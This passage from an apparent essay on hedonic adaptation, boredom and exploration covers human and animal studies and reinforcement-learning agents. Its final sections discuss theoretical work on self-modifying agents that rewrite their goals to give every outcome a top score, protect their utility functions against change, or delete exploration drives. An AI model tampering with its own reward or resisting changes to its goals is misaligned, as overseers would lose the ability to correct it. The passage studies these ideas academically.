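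The families adapted without striving more. Their reported satisfaction fell even though they did not aspire to more, which also counts against one explanation of adaptation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested that people may report less satisfaction after a gain because their aspirations have risen, even if they feel as good as before.

A defender of the treadmill theory could reply that these families had no way to strive. Nearly everyone who wanted better housing said they couldn't afford it, and people may not adopt a goal they know is out of reach. The survey also asked only about housing and location, so it would have missed a mother who had grown used to her new roof and might have turned her ambitions to her children's schooling. A similar experiment among people with savings and access to credit would be more informative. But the families had some control over how much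 they worked, and they didn't work more.

### Wanting what the neighbours have

The families who lost the lottery became more ambitious for a time. In the urban slums, after 16 months, they were 56% more likely than the winners to want a better house where they lived. Galiani and colleagues think these families were trying to keep up with their neighbours, though the experiment had no settlements without new houses for comparison. Eight months later, the difference had disappeared. The losers hadn't invested any more in their homes, and their satisfaction with life hadn't changed.

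Aspirations seem to have risen through comparison with other people and fallen when people couldn't achieve them. They fell much further among poorer families than among richer ones. In rural slums, where families already had worse housing and the new houses were further out of reach, aspirations never rose. These findings fit the idea that aspirations adjust to what a person can achieve, and are harder to reconcile with a treadmill on which the standard keeps rising.

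Deliberately raising people's aspirations can reduce their effort. McKenzie, Mohpal and Yang, in *Aspirations and Financial Decisions*, encouraged a random group of poor entrepreneurs in the Philippines to aim higher. The entrepreneurs set more ambitious savings goals, but nearly all fell far short. Two years later they had saved no more than the control group, had borrowed and invested less in their businesses, and felt less in control of their lives. Overly high aspirations also backfired in some of Dubey and colleagues' simulations.

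Feeling good may also encourage people to seek new things. Diener and colleagues cite research in which positive moods led people to approach others and take on goals, and they suggest that most people's baseline is above neutral because this makes them explore. If so, people might have less drive once their delight fades to mild contentment.

### Do lottery winners go back to work?

Lottery winners show what people do after a gain when they have plenty of choice. If their pleasure in the money faded and they felt driven to seek more, they might cut their hours at first and then gradually return to their previous earnings.

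*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found no such recovery among lottery winners in Sweden. Winners earned slightly less, about $1,000 less a year for every $100,000 they won. The drop came at once and lasted for years. Ordinary economics explains this without adaptation, because richer people can afford more leisure.

Most winners kept working and the reduction was small, but this is weak evidence for the treadmill, because a $100,000 prize isn't enough to retire on and people also work for company and purpose. The winners' life satisfaction also stayed higher, so the Swedish results don't clearly show people adapting and then striving harder. They are better evidence that a lasting gain in satisfaction doesn't make people idle, which supports Pearce's view that people could be happier and still motivated.

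### Happiness from one minute to the next

Adaptation over months may be a poor guide to how feelings direct behaviour, because most choices depend on much shorter experiences. Rutledge and colleagues' gambling experiment led to an equation for happiness on this scale:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × (sure rewards) + w₂ × (expected values) + w₃ × (prediction errors).

The first term, w₀, is the player's usual level of happiness. Sure rewards are the amounts a player took instead of gambling. An expected value is the average payment of a gamble the player chose, and a prediction error is the actual payment minus that average. Each of these three terms is a sum over recent rounds, with an amount from j rounds ago multiplied by γʲ, where γ is between 0 and 1. In this model γ determines how quickly the influence of past events fades, whereas in reinforcement learning it discounts future rewards.

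Suppose w₂ is 0.5, w₃ is 1 and γ is 0.5. A gamble with an even chance of paying 10 or nothing has an expected value of 5. A player who wins has a prediction error of 5 and gains 0.5 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 7.5 points of happiness. After one round, 3.75 of those points remain, and after five rounds about 0.2. If the gamble instead pays 10 nine times out of ten, the expected value is 9 and the prediction error from winning is 1, so a player who wins the same 10 gains only 0.5 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 5.5 points.

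More generally, a gamble that pays R adds

w₃ × R − (w₃ − w₂) × (expected value).

In the data, prediction errors had more weight than expected values, so higher expectations made players less happy with any given result. This resembles hedonic adaptation, but the equation produces only partial adaptation. With the weights above, a payment of 10 that the player fully expects still adds 5 points each time, so steady good results keep happiness above its usual level for as long as they last.

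The equation describes how people feel but not what they do next. To show that adaptation drives search, researchers would need evidence that players became more likely to try a different gamble after their happiness fell, and that doing so helped them win. Players in the experiment also knew the odds, so they had little reason to explore.

### Recovery without a moving standard

Even a complete return to baseline needn't mean that a person's standards have changed. Graham and Oswald propose that people have a stock of psychological resources, called hedonic capital, which includes friendships, health and self-esteem. The stock wears away over time, and people maintain it by reinvesting some of the resources it produces, for example by using an evening's energy to visit a friend. Whatever they don't reinvest becomes happiness.

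Suppose a person's stock is 100, a tenth of it wears away each year, and each year it produces resources equal to twice its square root. The person then has 20 units a year, reinvests 10 to replace what wears away, and enjoys the other 10 as happiness. If a friend moves abroad and the stock falls to 81, it produces 18. The person still reinvests 10, so happiness falls to 8. But only 8.1 units now wear away each year, so the stock grows and happiness climbs back towards 10. If good luck raises the stock to 121, happiness jumps to 12. The stock then loses 12.1 units a year and gains only 10, so it shrinks and happiness falls back towards 10.

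In both cases the person returns to baseline with the same standards and the same yearly effort. In the full model, people who suffer a loss also shift towards activities that rebuild the stock. That would be a kind of striving, but it is a response to loss, whereas people on the treadmill also strive after they have gained something.

This account fits events whose effects wear off, such as a holiday romance or a brief illness. It explains the slum experiment less well, because the houses stayed in good condition while satisfaction with their walls and roofs fell. The families' response to the houses must have changed.

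### Contrast effects without fading pleasure

Animals also respond to their present circumstances by comparing them with the past. In experiments from the 1940s, rats used to large amounts of food ran more slowly for a small amount than rats that had always received the small amount. Researchers call this a contrast effect. The reverse also occurs, with animals working harder after their conditions improve than animals that have always had good conditions. Contrast effects also appear in bees, starlings and newborn babies.

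In *Science* in 2013, John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston proposed that animals compare the present with the past because they don't know how their environment will change, and past conditions help them predict future ones. This is an alternative to explaining the animals' behaviour by disappointment and delight. The University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past* summarises the argument. An animal used to plenty should expect a sudden shortage to be brief and save its energy until conditions improve. An animal used to scarcity should expect the shortage to continue, so it can't wait for better conditions before it exerts itself.

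Suppose an animal lives in either a generous world, where 80% of days are rich in food, or a harsh one, where 20% are. Each day is independent of the last, and at first the two worlds are equally likely. Each rich day multiplies the odds that the animal is in the generous world by four, and each poor day divides them by four.

Two animals are each having a poor day. The first had three rich days before that, so the odds are 16 to 1 that its world is generous, and tomorrow has a 76% chance of being rich. The second had three poor days before that, so the odds are 256 to 1 that its world is harsh, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of being rich.

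Two animals each need one more meal by tomorrow night. Looking for it today carries a 3% risk of being eaten. If they wait, the risk will be 1% if tomorrow is rich in food and 5% if it is poor, since a hungry animal has to search for longer. Because the animals have different chances of a rich day tomorrow, the average risk from waiting is 1.9% for the first, which should rest, and 4.2% for the second, which should go out now. They make different choices under the same conditions today, even though the calculation doesn't include feelings.

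The same reasoning gives the opposite contrast when conditions improve. Suppose today is rich, and the animals can collect an extra meal for tomorrow at a risk of 2%. An animal that has had three poor days estimates a 24% chance that tomorrow will be rich, so waiting carries an average risk of 4.1% and it should stock up. An animal that has had three rich days faces an average risk of only 1.8% from waiting, so it should rest. If the rich days continue, the first animal should stop stocking up on the fifth, when its average risk from waiting has fallen to 1.9%.

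The value of the food stayed the same, and only this animal's forecast changed. To an observer, the animal might seem to have been excited by its good fortune and then grown used to it. Optimal inference can therefore produce both an initial reaction to a change and its gradual disappearance, without a separate mechanism that makes pleasure fade.

The inference account also differs from the treadmill in when it predicts effort will rise. On the treadmill, people strive again once a gain has become familiar. In the example, the animal works hardest while the gain is new and works less once it has learned to rely on the gain.

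Feelings could still be how an animal carries out the calculation. A rat that felt disappointed, and so valued the food less, would also run more slowly, so the old experiments fit both accounts. The accounts predict different behavior when an animal already knows how its world behaves. In the example, an animal certain it lived in the harsh world should look for food on a poor day regardless of the previous three days, so the contrast effect would disappear. If feelings adjust automatically to recent rewards, the effect should remain. Researchers could test this by switching rats between large and small rewards in a fixed pattern until the rats had learned it, then checking whether they still ran more slowly for the small reward when it followed a large one.

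## How machines explore with schedules and with boredom-like signals

Machines offer a cleaner test than animals of whether a boredom-like signal helps. A programmer can delete one term from a learning agent, run the agent again and compare the results, whereas nobody can remove a rat's disappointment without changing the rest of the rat. In this work, "boredom" is the name of a quantity in a program and doesn't imply that the program feels anything.

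### A reward that runs out

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed artificial boredom around 1990. His agents had a world model, which predicted what the agent would observe after each action, and a controller, which chose the actions. In his first design, the controller received a reward whenever the world model made a wrong prediction, so it sought out situations that the model couldn't yet predict. As the model learned, its errors and the reward shrank, so the controller became "bored" and moved on to other situations.

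Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out a flaw in this design. If part of the world is random, predictions about it will keep failing, and the controller can collect rewards there forever without the model learning anything. He instead rewarded the controller for reductions in error. An extra network estimated how wrong the model was likely to be in each situation and updated that estimate after every observation. The reward was the old estimate minus the new one.

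For example, suppose an agent can visit a room with a learnable pattern or a room full of random noise, and each visit to the first room halves the model's error there:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern room, error | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pattern room, fall in error | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise room, error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Noise room, fall in error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

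A controller rewarded for error visits the pattern room once, then moves to the noise room and stays there because it earns 5 instead of 4. A controller rewarded for falling error ignores the noise and keeps learning the pattern until its error would fall faster in another room. People in the number-prediction games studied by Geana's group behaved more like the second controller, since they found both the random and the fully predictable games more boring than the learnable ones.

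Schmidhuber tested the second design in a simulated world with 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly at random and partly in fixed ways. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent acted at random. However, random action is a weak baseline, and Schmidhuber reports no trial of the first design in the same world, so the experiment doesn't show how much the change of reward contributed.

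In this design, boredom is just the absence of a reward. The controller leaves a mastered room because other rooms offer more reward, and it receives no penalty for staying. Pearce hopes for something similar in people, where a stale activity would become less attractive but not unpleasant.

The design is less suitable for a changing environment, because a controller that has mastered a room gets no reward for rechecking it. Only the occasional random actions in Schmidhuber's algorithm would reveal that the room had changed. Sutton had instead made an agent more likely to repeat an experiment the longer it had gone without doing so. Schmidhuber objected that such methods waste time on places where there is little left to learn, but an agent can't notice changes without making some visits that turn out to be wasted.

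### Devaluing what is already known

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, based boredom on two predictors. The forward model predicts what will happen next from the agent's situation and action, while the meta-model must make the same prediction without knowing the action. Yu and colleagues compare them to a child throwing a ball and a dog trying to catch it. The dog gradually learns the child's usual throws, so the child has to invent new ones to keep the game interesting.

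The agent becomes bored as the gap between the forward model's prediction and the meta-model's prediction narrows, and its reward is the amount by which the gap has just narrowed. Suppose an agent has usually gone left rather than right, so the meta-model gives left a 90% chance and right a 10% chance. If the forward model is certain of the result, the gap in bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the meta-model's probability for that result. Suppose also that each observation moves the meta-model a tenth of the way towards what happened. Going left again raises the probability of left from 90% to 91% and narrows the gap by 0.02 bits, while going right raises the probability of right from 10% to 19% and narrows the gap by 0.93 bits. The agent therefore gets a much larger reward for the action it has taken less often.

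Yu and colleagues tested this in a simulated square where one point attracted the agent and others repelled it. The agents had 30,000 steps to collect their own data and then trained their forward models on it for as long again. The researchers ran each kind of agent 128 times and measured how well its forward model predicted movements across the whole square:

| How the agent got its data | Final prediction error |
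|---|---|
| Researchers supplied evenly spread data | 0.84% |
| Boredom reward | 1.24% |
| Reward for improving the forward model | 1.29% |
| Meaningless random rewards | 1.63% |
| Random actions | 22.15% |

The agent in the third row is the closest to Schmidhuber's second design. The boredom agent outperformed it by only 0.05 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant. The boredom agent's much larger advantage over random actions is weak evidence that boredom helps, because the randomly acting agent got trapped near the attracting point. Agents trained on meaningless rewards also avoided most of the resulting error, so nearly all the improvement required no informative signal, and the boredom reward accounts for at most the last 0.4 points.

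### Routes that shrink with use

A third version of artificial boredom shrinks an agent's map along routes the agent has used. In *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* by Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022), an agent explores a maze while learning a map on which places a few steps apart lie close together. It chooses one of eight directions on the map, uses learned skills to travel that way, and earns more reward the further a series of skills takes it across the map. If one corridor is 10 units long on the map and another is 6, the agent prefers the first. Once repeated trips have shrunk the first to 5, the second becomes more rewarding.

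Erraqabi and colleagues then removed the boredom term. In a T-shaped maze, the agent explored one corridor and ignored the other. In a U-shaped maze, it stopped at the end of the first corridor, and in a four-room maze, it stopped after the second room. With the term, it explored all three mazes completely.

This is more direct evidence for a boredom-like signal, because the researchers changed only one term. But that term also improves the map. Even when the researchers sampled locations evenly across each maze, so the agent didn't have to explore, the maps were misleading without the term. In the four-room maze, the third and fourth rooms appeared about equally far from the first, although the agent has to pass through the third to reach the fourth. Without the term, the agent may therefore have explored less partly because its map was poor. The researchers also had to choose the term's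 strength. They set it at 2 in these mazes and at 5 in larger ones with a simulated four-legged robot.

### Lowering the random-action rate

In the simplest explicit schedule, the agent takes a random action with some probability and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. The designer lowers that probability over time and has no signal to tune.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices. If it chooses at random at a constant rate of 10%, it makes 100 random choices on average. If the rate instead falls steadily from 20% to 0, the average is still 100, but 75 come in the first half, when the agent has more time to use what it learns. The falling rate is a disadvantage if payoffs change late, because the agent makes on average only one random choice in its last 100, compared with ten at the constant rate, and could easily miss the change.

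Random actions are also a poor way to reach distant rewards. If an agent has to make 20 correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, its chance of doing so at random is about one in 1.1 trillion. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) note in *Agent57* that some Atari games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, can require hundreds of actions before the first reward.

### Letting an algorithm choose how much to explore

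Researchers have long used 57 Atari games to test whether one learning method can handle many different problems. Agent57, from the company DeepMind, was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all of them. ("Deep" means that it stored what it learned in a neural network with many layers.) Its reward was

game reward + β × novelty reward,

where β sets how much novelty counts. Part of the novelty reward fades quickly as the agent sees similar screens within one game and resets when the next game begins. That part is multiplied by a second measure of novelty, which fades slowly over the whole of training but can't push the multiplier below 1 or above 5. A screen that is new in this game may therefore earn five times the basic reward early in training, and it still earns the basic reward later. The agent can lose interest in a place for the rest of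 a game without losing interest in it permanently.

Agent57 learned 32 policies, or ways of playing, each with its own β and discount factor. The exploratory policies had a high β and a lower discount factor, while the exploitative ones gave novelty little or no weight and gave distant rewards more. Before each game, a version of the UCB algorithm chose which policy to use. It used results only from recent games because a policy's score changes as the agent learns. It compared the policies by game score alone, so novelty counted only if it eventually helped the agent score.

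In four games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, Agent57 began with exploratory policies and later shifted to exploitative ones. This resembles the designer's falling schedule, but nobody had specified when the shift should happen. In Hero, exploratory policies generally stayed best throughout. The ideal discount factor also differed between games. In Skiing, the only reward comes at the end, so the agent needs to look far ahead. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 90% of its value with a discount factor of 0.9999, but only 0.004% with 0.99. R2D2, an older agent, could beat the human benchmark in Skiing with 0.9999, but using it in every game made learning unstable.

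Badia and colleagues isolated part of the benefit by giving R2D2 an algorithm that chose only its discount factor. This raised the number of games in which it beat the human benchmark from 52 to 54. Agent57's predecessor, Never Give Up, had the novelty reward but used all its policies equally often. It beat the benchmark in 51 games, so a fading novelty signal was not enough by itself. Agent57 also had other improvements, and it needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the benchmark in Skiing, so its success shouldn't be credited to the choosing algorithm alone.

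One of those improvements was to learn the value of game rewards and the value of novelty in separate networks. Badia and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a room that is empty except for a coin, which ends the game when the agent takes it. The agent scores by going straight to the coin, but it sees the most by avoiding the coin and visiting everywhere else. When one network had to learn both values, a strong novelty reward prevented even the exploitative policy from learning to fetch the coin. On ten difficult games, Agent57's score fell by more than 20% without the separation. These results support the earlier argument for keeping an exploration bonus apart from the estimate of reward.

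Agent57 has a signal that fades with familiarity and an explicit rule that sets the signal's weight, so it doesn't fit neatly into either the "keep" or the "replace" answer. A later agent, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), builds on this design.

### Switching when predictions fail

Agent57 chooses how much to explore once per game, while an agent with a random-action rate decides at every step whether to explore. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) studied the range in between, where an agent explores for a while and then returns to exploiting within the same game. They compare this to learning to ride a bicycle, where a person sets aside time to practise instead of turning the handlebars once every few minutes between other activities.

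An agent can switch into exploration blindly or in response to a trigger. A blind agent follows a counter, such as "explore after every 100 steps", or switches with a fixed probability. The main trigger that Pîslar and colleagues tested measures whether the agent's past expectations have come true. It equals the size, ignoring the sign, of

value expected k steps ago − rewards received since − value expected now,

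with later amounts discounted. Suppose an agent expected a total of 10 five steps ago, has received 2 since then and now expects 3 more. Leaving out discounting, the trigger is 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. If it now expects 8 more, the trigger is 0, because everything is going as predicted. If it expects 14 more, the trigger is 6. Good surprises therefore encourage exploration as much as bad ones do.

The trigger is highest when the agent's predictions are failing, on the theory that an uncertain agent should explore. Boredom, as Agrawal and colleagues model it, instead arises when there is nothing left to learn. An agent that had mastered its surroundings would have a trigger close to 0 and, with a fixed threshold, would hardly ever look for anything better.

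Pîslar and colleagues avoided a fixed threshold because the size of the trigger varies between games and can shrink as the agent learns. They adopted a mechanism that they call homeostasis, after the way brain cells regulate their activity. It subtracts the trigger's recent average, divides by its recent standard deviation and takes the exponential of the result, which is called x below. The probability of switching is then

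target rate × x ÷ (recent average of x),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the target rate is 1%, the trigger has recently averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the recent average of x is 1.65. A trigger of 9 is two standard deviations above its average, so x is 7.4 and the agent has a 4.5% chance of switching. A trigger of 5 gives a 0.6% chance. If the agent improves until the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a trigger of only 0.9 gives the same 4.5% chance that 9 used to give.

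The agent thus gets used to a level of surprise and starts reacting to smaller surprises. This is the moving neutral point of adaptation-level theory, applied to surprise instead of pleasure. This adaptation also keeps a skilled agent exploring, because its average switching rate stays near the target however accurate its predictions become. An algorithm like the one in Agent57 can choose the target rate based on the agent's scores.

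Pîslar and colleagues tested many combinations on seven Atari games, with three runs per game. Switching within a game gave better overall results than deciding step by step or once per game. The total amount of exploration didn't predict scores well, so its timing mattered too. In one comparison on Frostbite and Gravitar, both agents spent 10% of their time exploring, in spells of ten steps. The agent that used the trigger to time its spells did better in both games than the one that spaced them evenly.

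However, the evidence for the trigger itself is mixed. In another comparison covering four games, it clearly beat its blind equivalent only in Frostbite. The best results in Phoenix came from a blind agent whose settings adapted during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent used the trigger both to start and to stop exploring, which forced it to keep exploring a lot. Agents that began each game by exploring did consistently better in some games and worse in others. With only three runs per game, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that one setting works in every game.

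Like a feeling, the trigger depends on the agent's own state and interrupts what the agent is doing. Unlike boredom in the model by Chater and colleagues, it doesn't change the value of the present activity, and the agent can't decide to ignore it once the trigger fires. Forced exploration can hurt performance. In Frostbite, random moves easily kill the player, and agents that switched with a fixed probability did better than those that followed a counter. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the agents switching with a fixed probability sometimes happened to make very few random moves in a game, which let them get further.

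### Rescaled rewards and moving baselines

Many learning agents adjust their rewards as they improve, which looks like hedonic adaptation. The agents that Pîslar and colleagues trained kept running statistics on their rewards and used these statistics to rescale their learning signal, so that the same settings could work in games with very different scores. A simple version of rescaling would divide each reward by the typical size of the agent's recent totals. If those totals grew from 10 to 100, the rescaled value of a reward of 5 would shrink from 0.5 to 0.05.

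Scaling rewards down is closer to desensitization than to a moving neutral point, because every response shrinks. It doesn't change which option is best as long as the agent divides all its rewards by the same number, but it can change how much the agent explores if a novelty bonus stays the same size. With a bonus of 0.3 for visiting a new place, the agent would prefer a familiar reward that counts as 0.5, but switch to the new place once that reward counts as 0.05. Success would then make the agent explore more, as treadmill theories suggest, but only as a side effect of the scaling. Pîslar and colleagues mention changing reward scales as one reason it may be easier to set an exploration budget than to choose the size of a bonus.

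Other methods subtract an average. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, compare several ways of training language models by reinforcement learning, including some that judge each attempt at a task against a group of other attempts. Suppose a model makes 24 attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Successful attempts | Group average | Signal for a success | Signal for a failure |
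|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 18 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | – |

The signal for success fades as success becomes normal, just as a pay rise does. But the purpose is to reduce noise in learning, and on average the subtraction doesn't change what the model learns to prefer. Training adjusts the probabilities of possible actions, which always add up to 1, so a constant that favours every action equally has no overall effect. (Including an attempt in its own average makes the expected adjustment one twenty-fourth smaller but leaves its direction unchanged.)

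In Dubey and colleagues' agents, a fixed aspiration level lowered the estimates for options they had tried but not for untried ones, which made the untried options relatively more attractive. The group average doesn't give untried actions this advantage. When all 24 attempts succeed, every signal is 0 and the model stops changing, whereas a person on the hedonic treadmill would start wanting something better. An agent that judges itself only against its own average can therefore adapt completely and stop looking for better options.

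### Training language models to explore

Jiang and colleagues report that language models acting as agents don't explore reliably without substantial help, and that ordinary reinforcement learning makes their behaviour less varied. They sampled several attempts at each problem, grouped identical ones and measured how unpredictable the results were. The untrained model's attempts varied the most but rarely succeeded. Ordinary training raised the success rate but made the attempts more alike, so further attempts were of little use if the first failed.

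An alternative called LaMer gives the model up to three attempts at the same problem during training. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and can read it during the next attempt. The reward for an action includes the success of later attempts, discounted more the later they come. An early attempt can therefore earn credit for uncovering useful information even if it fails.

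Suppose a cautious strategy has a 40% chance of success on each of two attempts. An exploratory strategy has only a 20% chance on the first attempt, but a failure reveals enough to raise the chance on the second to 80%. With the discount factor of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues normally used, the cautious strategy is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the exploratory one is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. If training counted only the first attempt, the cautious strategy would be worth more, at 0.4 compared with 0.2.

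The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the game Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary method:

| Task | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | LaMer, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, up to 3 attempts | LaMer, up to 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
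| Online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the shop, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt but much better by the third, as expected of an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. Ordinary training would be better for a user who needed the first attempt to succeed. LaMer's success rate rose far more over three attempts, even though both methods used the same number of attempts per training update. LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another.

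Reflecting on its failures also helped the model. When it could see only its previous moves, its success rate in Sokoban fell from 55.9% to 34.8%. With only its reflections, it did slightly better than with both, perhaps because the reflections were shorter and more focused. The advantage of LaMer's training extended to unfamiliar tasks. After training on four kinds of simulated household chores, the model succeeded 81% of the time at a new kind, cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58% after ordinary training.

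LaMer trains a model to explore without a boredom signal or an exploration schedule. The designer rewards the results of exploration during training, and the model learns how to explore from those rewards. The designer still has to choose a discount factor, which sets how much later attempts count. A factor of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and the shopping task, while Minesweeper benefited from 0.9.

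In these tasks, the model always received feedback on whether an attempt had succeeded, so it could try again after a failure. Open-ended work such as research often lacks this feedback. There, an agent that overrated its first answer would have no reason to look for a better one, however well it had learned to explore.

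## What agents that can edit themselves would keep under competition

Evolution shaped the exploration signals of people and animals, and programmers chose those of the machines described so far. An agent that could rewrite its own signals might stop itself from feeling bored or getting used to its successes. It would choose its edits according to its goals, but whether the edited version lasted would depend on its rivals.

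### A useful mistake about future feelings

People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mainly because of the weather, but Californians are no happier than people elsewhere. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) explains why people might have evolved to make such mistakes. It distinguishes decision utility, the satisfaction that guides a choice, from experienced utility, the satisfaction a person feels afterwards.

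Robson and Samuelson's result depends on the two constraints in Rayo and Becker's model, that feelings are bounded and that nearly equal feelings are hard to tell apart. They add a second choice, which the agent makes after seeing how the first turned out.

Suppose a forager chooses a valley and then a tree in that valley. The best trees yield about 60 pieces of fruit in the poor valley and about 160 in the rich one. To compare trees accurately, the forager needs a reference point close to the best trees' yield in its current valley. Even the best tree in either valley then beats the reference point only about half the time. A forager in the poor valley who foresaw this would expect equal satisfaction from both valleys and have no reason to walk to the rich one, but one who expected to keep the poor valley's reference point would go.

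The mistake lets evolution use the same narrow range of feeling to motivate both choices. In the model, misled agents choose what is best for their fitness, as long as their perceptual errors are very small.

An agent that sees through the deception can end up worse off. In another of Robson and Samuelson's examples, an agent decides how much to invest, from 0 to 1. If it invests x, it loses x² in the first period. If that loss carries over in full, it loses x² again in the second period, when the investment also returns 2x. The total is 2x − 2x². A misled agent invests 0.5 and gets the highest possible total, 0.5. An agent that correctly foresees its feelings knows that its reference point will fall to allow for the losses, so it considers only the 2x. It invests 1 and gets a total of 0, the same as if it had invested nothing.

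Foresight does this damage only if the agent is trying to feel satisfied. An agent that wanted the fruit itself could walk to the rich valley knowing that it would soon feel no better off, and let its reference point move when it arrived. It would still need adaptation to compare the trees, but it would not need to mispredict its feelings. This argument goes beyond the model. Robson and Samuelson conclude only that people who chose by their true future feelings would lose fitness, and add that people have no duty to maximise fitness. The California finding shows that people mispredict their happiness, but not that evolution favoured the error.

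### Contentment on demand

An agent that recognized the deception and could edit itself might skip the search and make itself content at once. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the appeal of this edit depends on how the agent evaluates its future. The paper compares three kinds of agent, each scoring every step between 0 and 1.

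For example, suppose an agent's current goal is to make discoveries, and its discount factor is 0.9. Searching scores 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 6. The agent could rewrite its goal so that every step scores 1 whatever happens. It would then stop searching and make only occasional lucky discoveries, worth 0.1 per step by the old goal.

| Kind of agent | How it judges the edit | Value of not editing | Value of editing |
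|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the new goal | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By the present goal, without foreseeing that it will stop searching | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By the present goal, foreseeing that it will stop searching | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always do best by changing its goal to give everything the top score, so it makes the edit. A realistic agent refuses it. If it starts out choosing optimally, it makes only edits that leave its choices just as good by its original goal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the edit, so it may ruin itself by accident. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent that edits itself only for a definite improvement will change neither its goal nor its discount factor, which determines how much exploration is worthwhile.

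These theorems describe ideal agents that know what every edit will do, and they don't specify the agent's goal. A realistic agent whose present goal was never to feel bored would delete its boredom. Steve Omohundro gives a similar example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot whose goal is a high number in its win counter can raise the number directly, while one whose goal is to win games has to play.

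Selection would probably remove many agents that gave in to this temptation. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, points out that drug addicts who care more about the next dose than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. But Everitt and colleagues warn that a contented agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its contentment. Such an agent could still compete, and it would have a reason to search for threats and resources even after it stopped caring about discoveries.

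### Protecting the goal but not the boredom

An agent might instead be tempted to leave the mechanism untouched because its present goals depend on it. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the scores by which they rank outcomes. In his talk, he imagines an agent that loves books acquiring the goal of burning them. It would then spend the rest of its existence working against everything it now wants, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

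The argument assumes that the agent can predict the effects of an edit and judges them by its present goals, as Everitt's realistic agent does. It also assumes the agent has consistent preferences to protect. Omohundro expects agents to become consistent because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and never be better off. Rivals can exploit such preferences, so an agent that examines itself may want to remove them before that happens.

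Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh question this step in *AI prediction case study 5*. People have inconsistent preferences, yet they rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An agent with inconsistent goals might also worry that making them consistent would delete something it cared about. Armstrong and his co-authors think the pressure to become consistent is greatest where rivals will exploit any weakness. A person who can't tell whether they enjoy novelty for its own sake or for what it teaches them would therefore have reason to be careful about editing out boredom, at least while competition is mild.

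Omohundro describes three cases in which even a consistent agent may have reason to change its goals: the goal refers to the agent's own stored goal, the goal takes up too much memory, or a visible desire for revenge would deter attackers in a conflict. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the third idea, arguing that agents might change their goals to bargain, promise and threaten more effectively, and that fierce competition could lead them all to nearly the same goals. For instance, an agent known to tire of long projects might delete that tendency to win a long contract. The reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that other agents can see the change.

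Goal protection also does little to preserve boredom if boredom is only a means to a goal. An agent whose goal is to make discoveries has no reason to keep boredom, which is unpleasant, once it has a better way to make them. It may even delete boredom that is still useful. Everitt and colleagues note that rules such as taking occasional random actions usually lower the score an agent expects given its own beliefs, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

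The earlier choice between a sure 6 and an untried option that pays 10 or 0 shows the danger. Suppose the true chance of a 10 is one half, but the agent believes it is 1%. With ten rounds left, the agent calculates that trying the option would yield an average total of about 54.5, compared with 60 for staying. It would therefore delete any boredom that pushed it to try the option. With the true odds, trying it would yield an average total of 77. Boredom could have led the agent to correct its false belief, but an agent with that belief would see the boredom as a defect. To see its value, the agent would have to consider that its beliefs might be badly wrong.

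### Work without play

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what happens when agents with different motives compete for resources. People enjoy humour, art, games and conversation for their own sake. A taste for these things helped their ancestors, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that it will always help. In a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest workers do nothing but dull, repetitive tasks that slightly improve some measure of output. They outcompete eudaemonic agents, his term for those that still have conscious experiences and hobbies.

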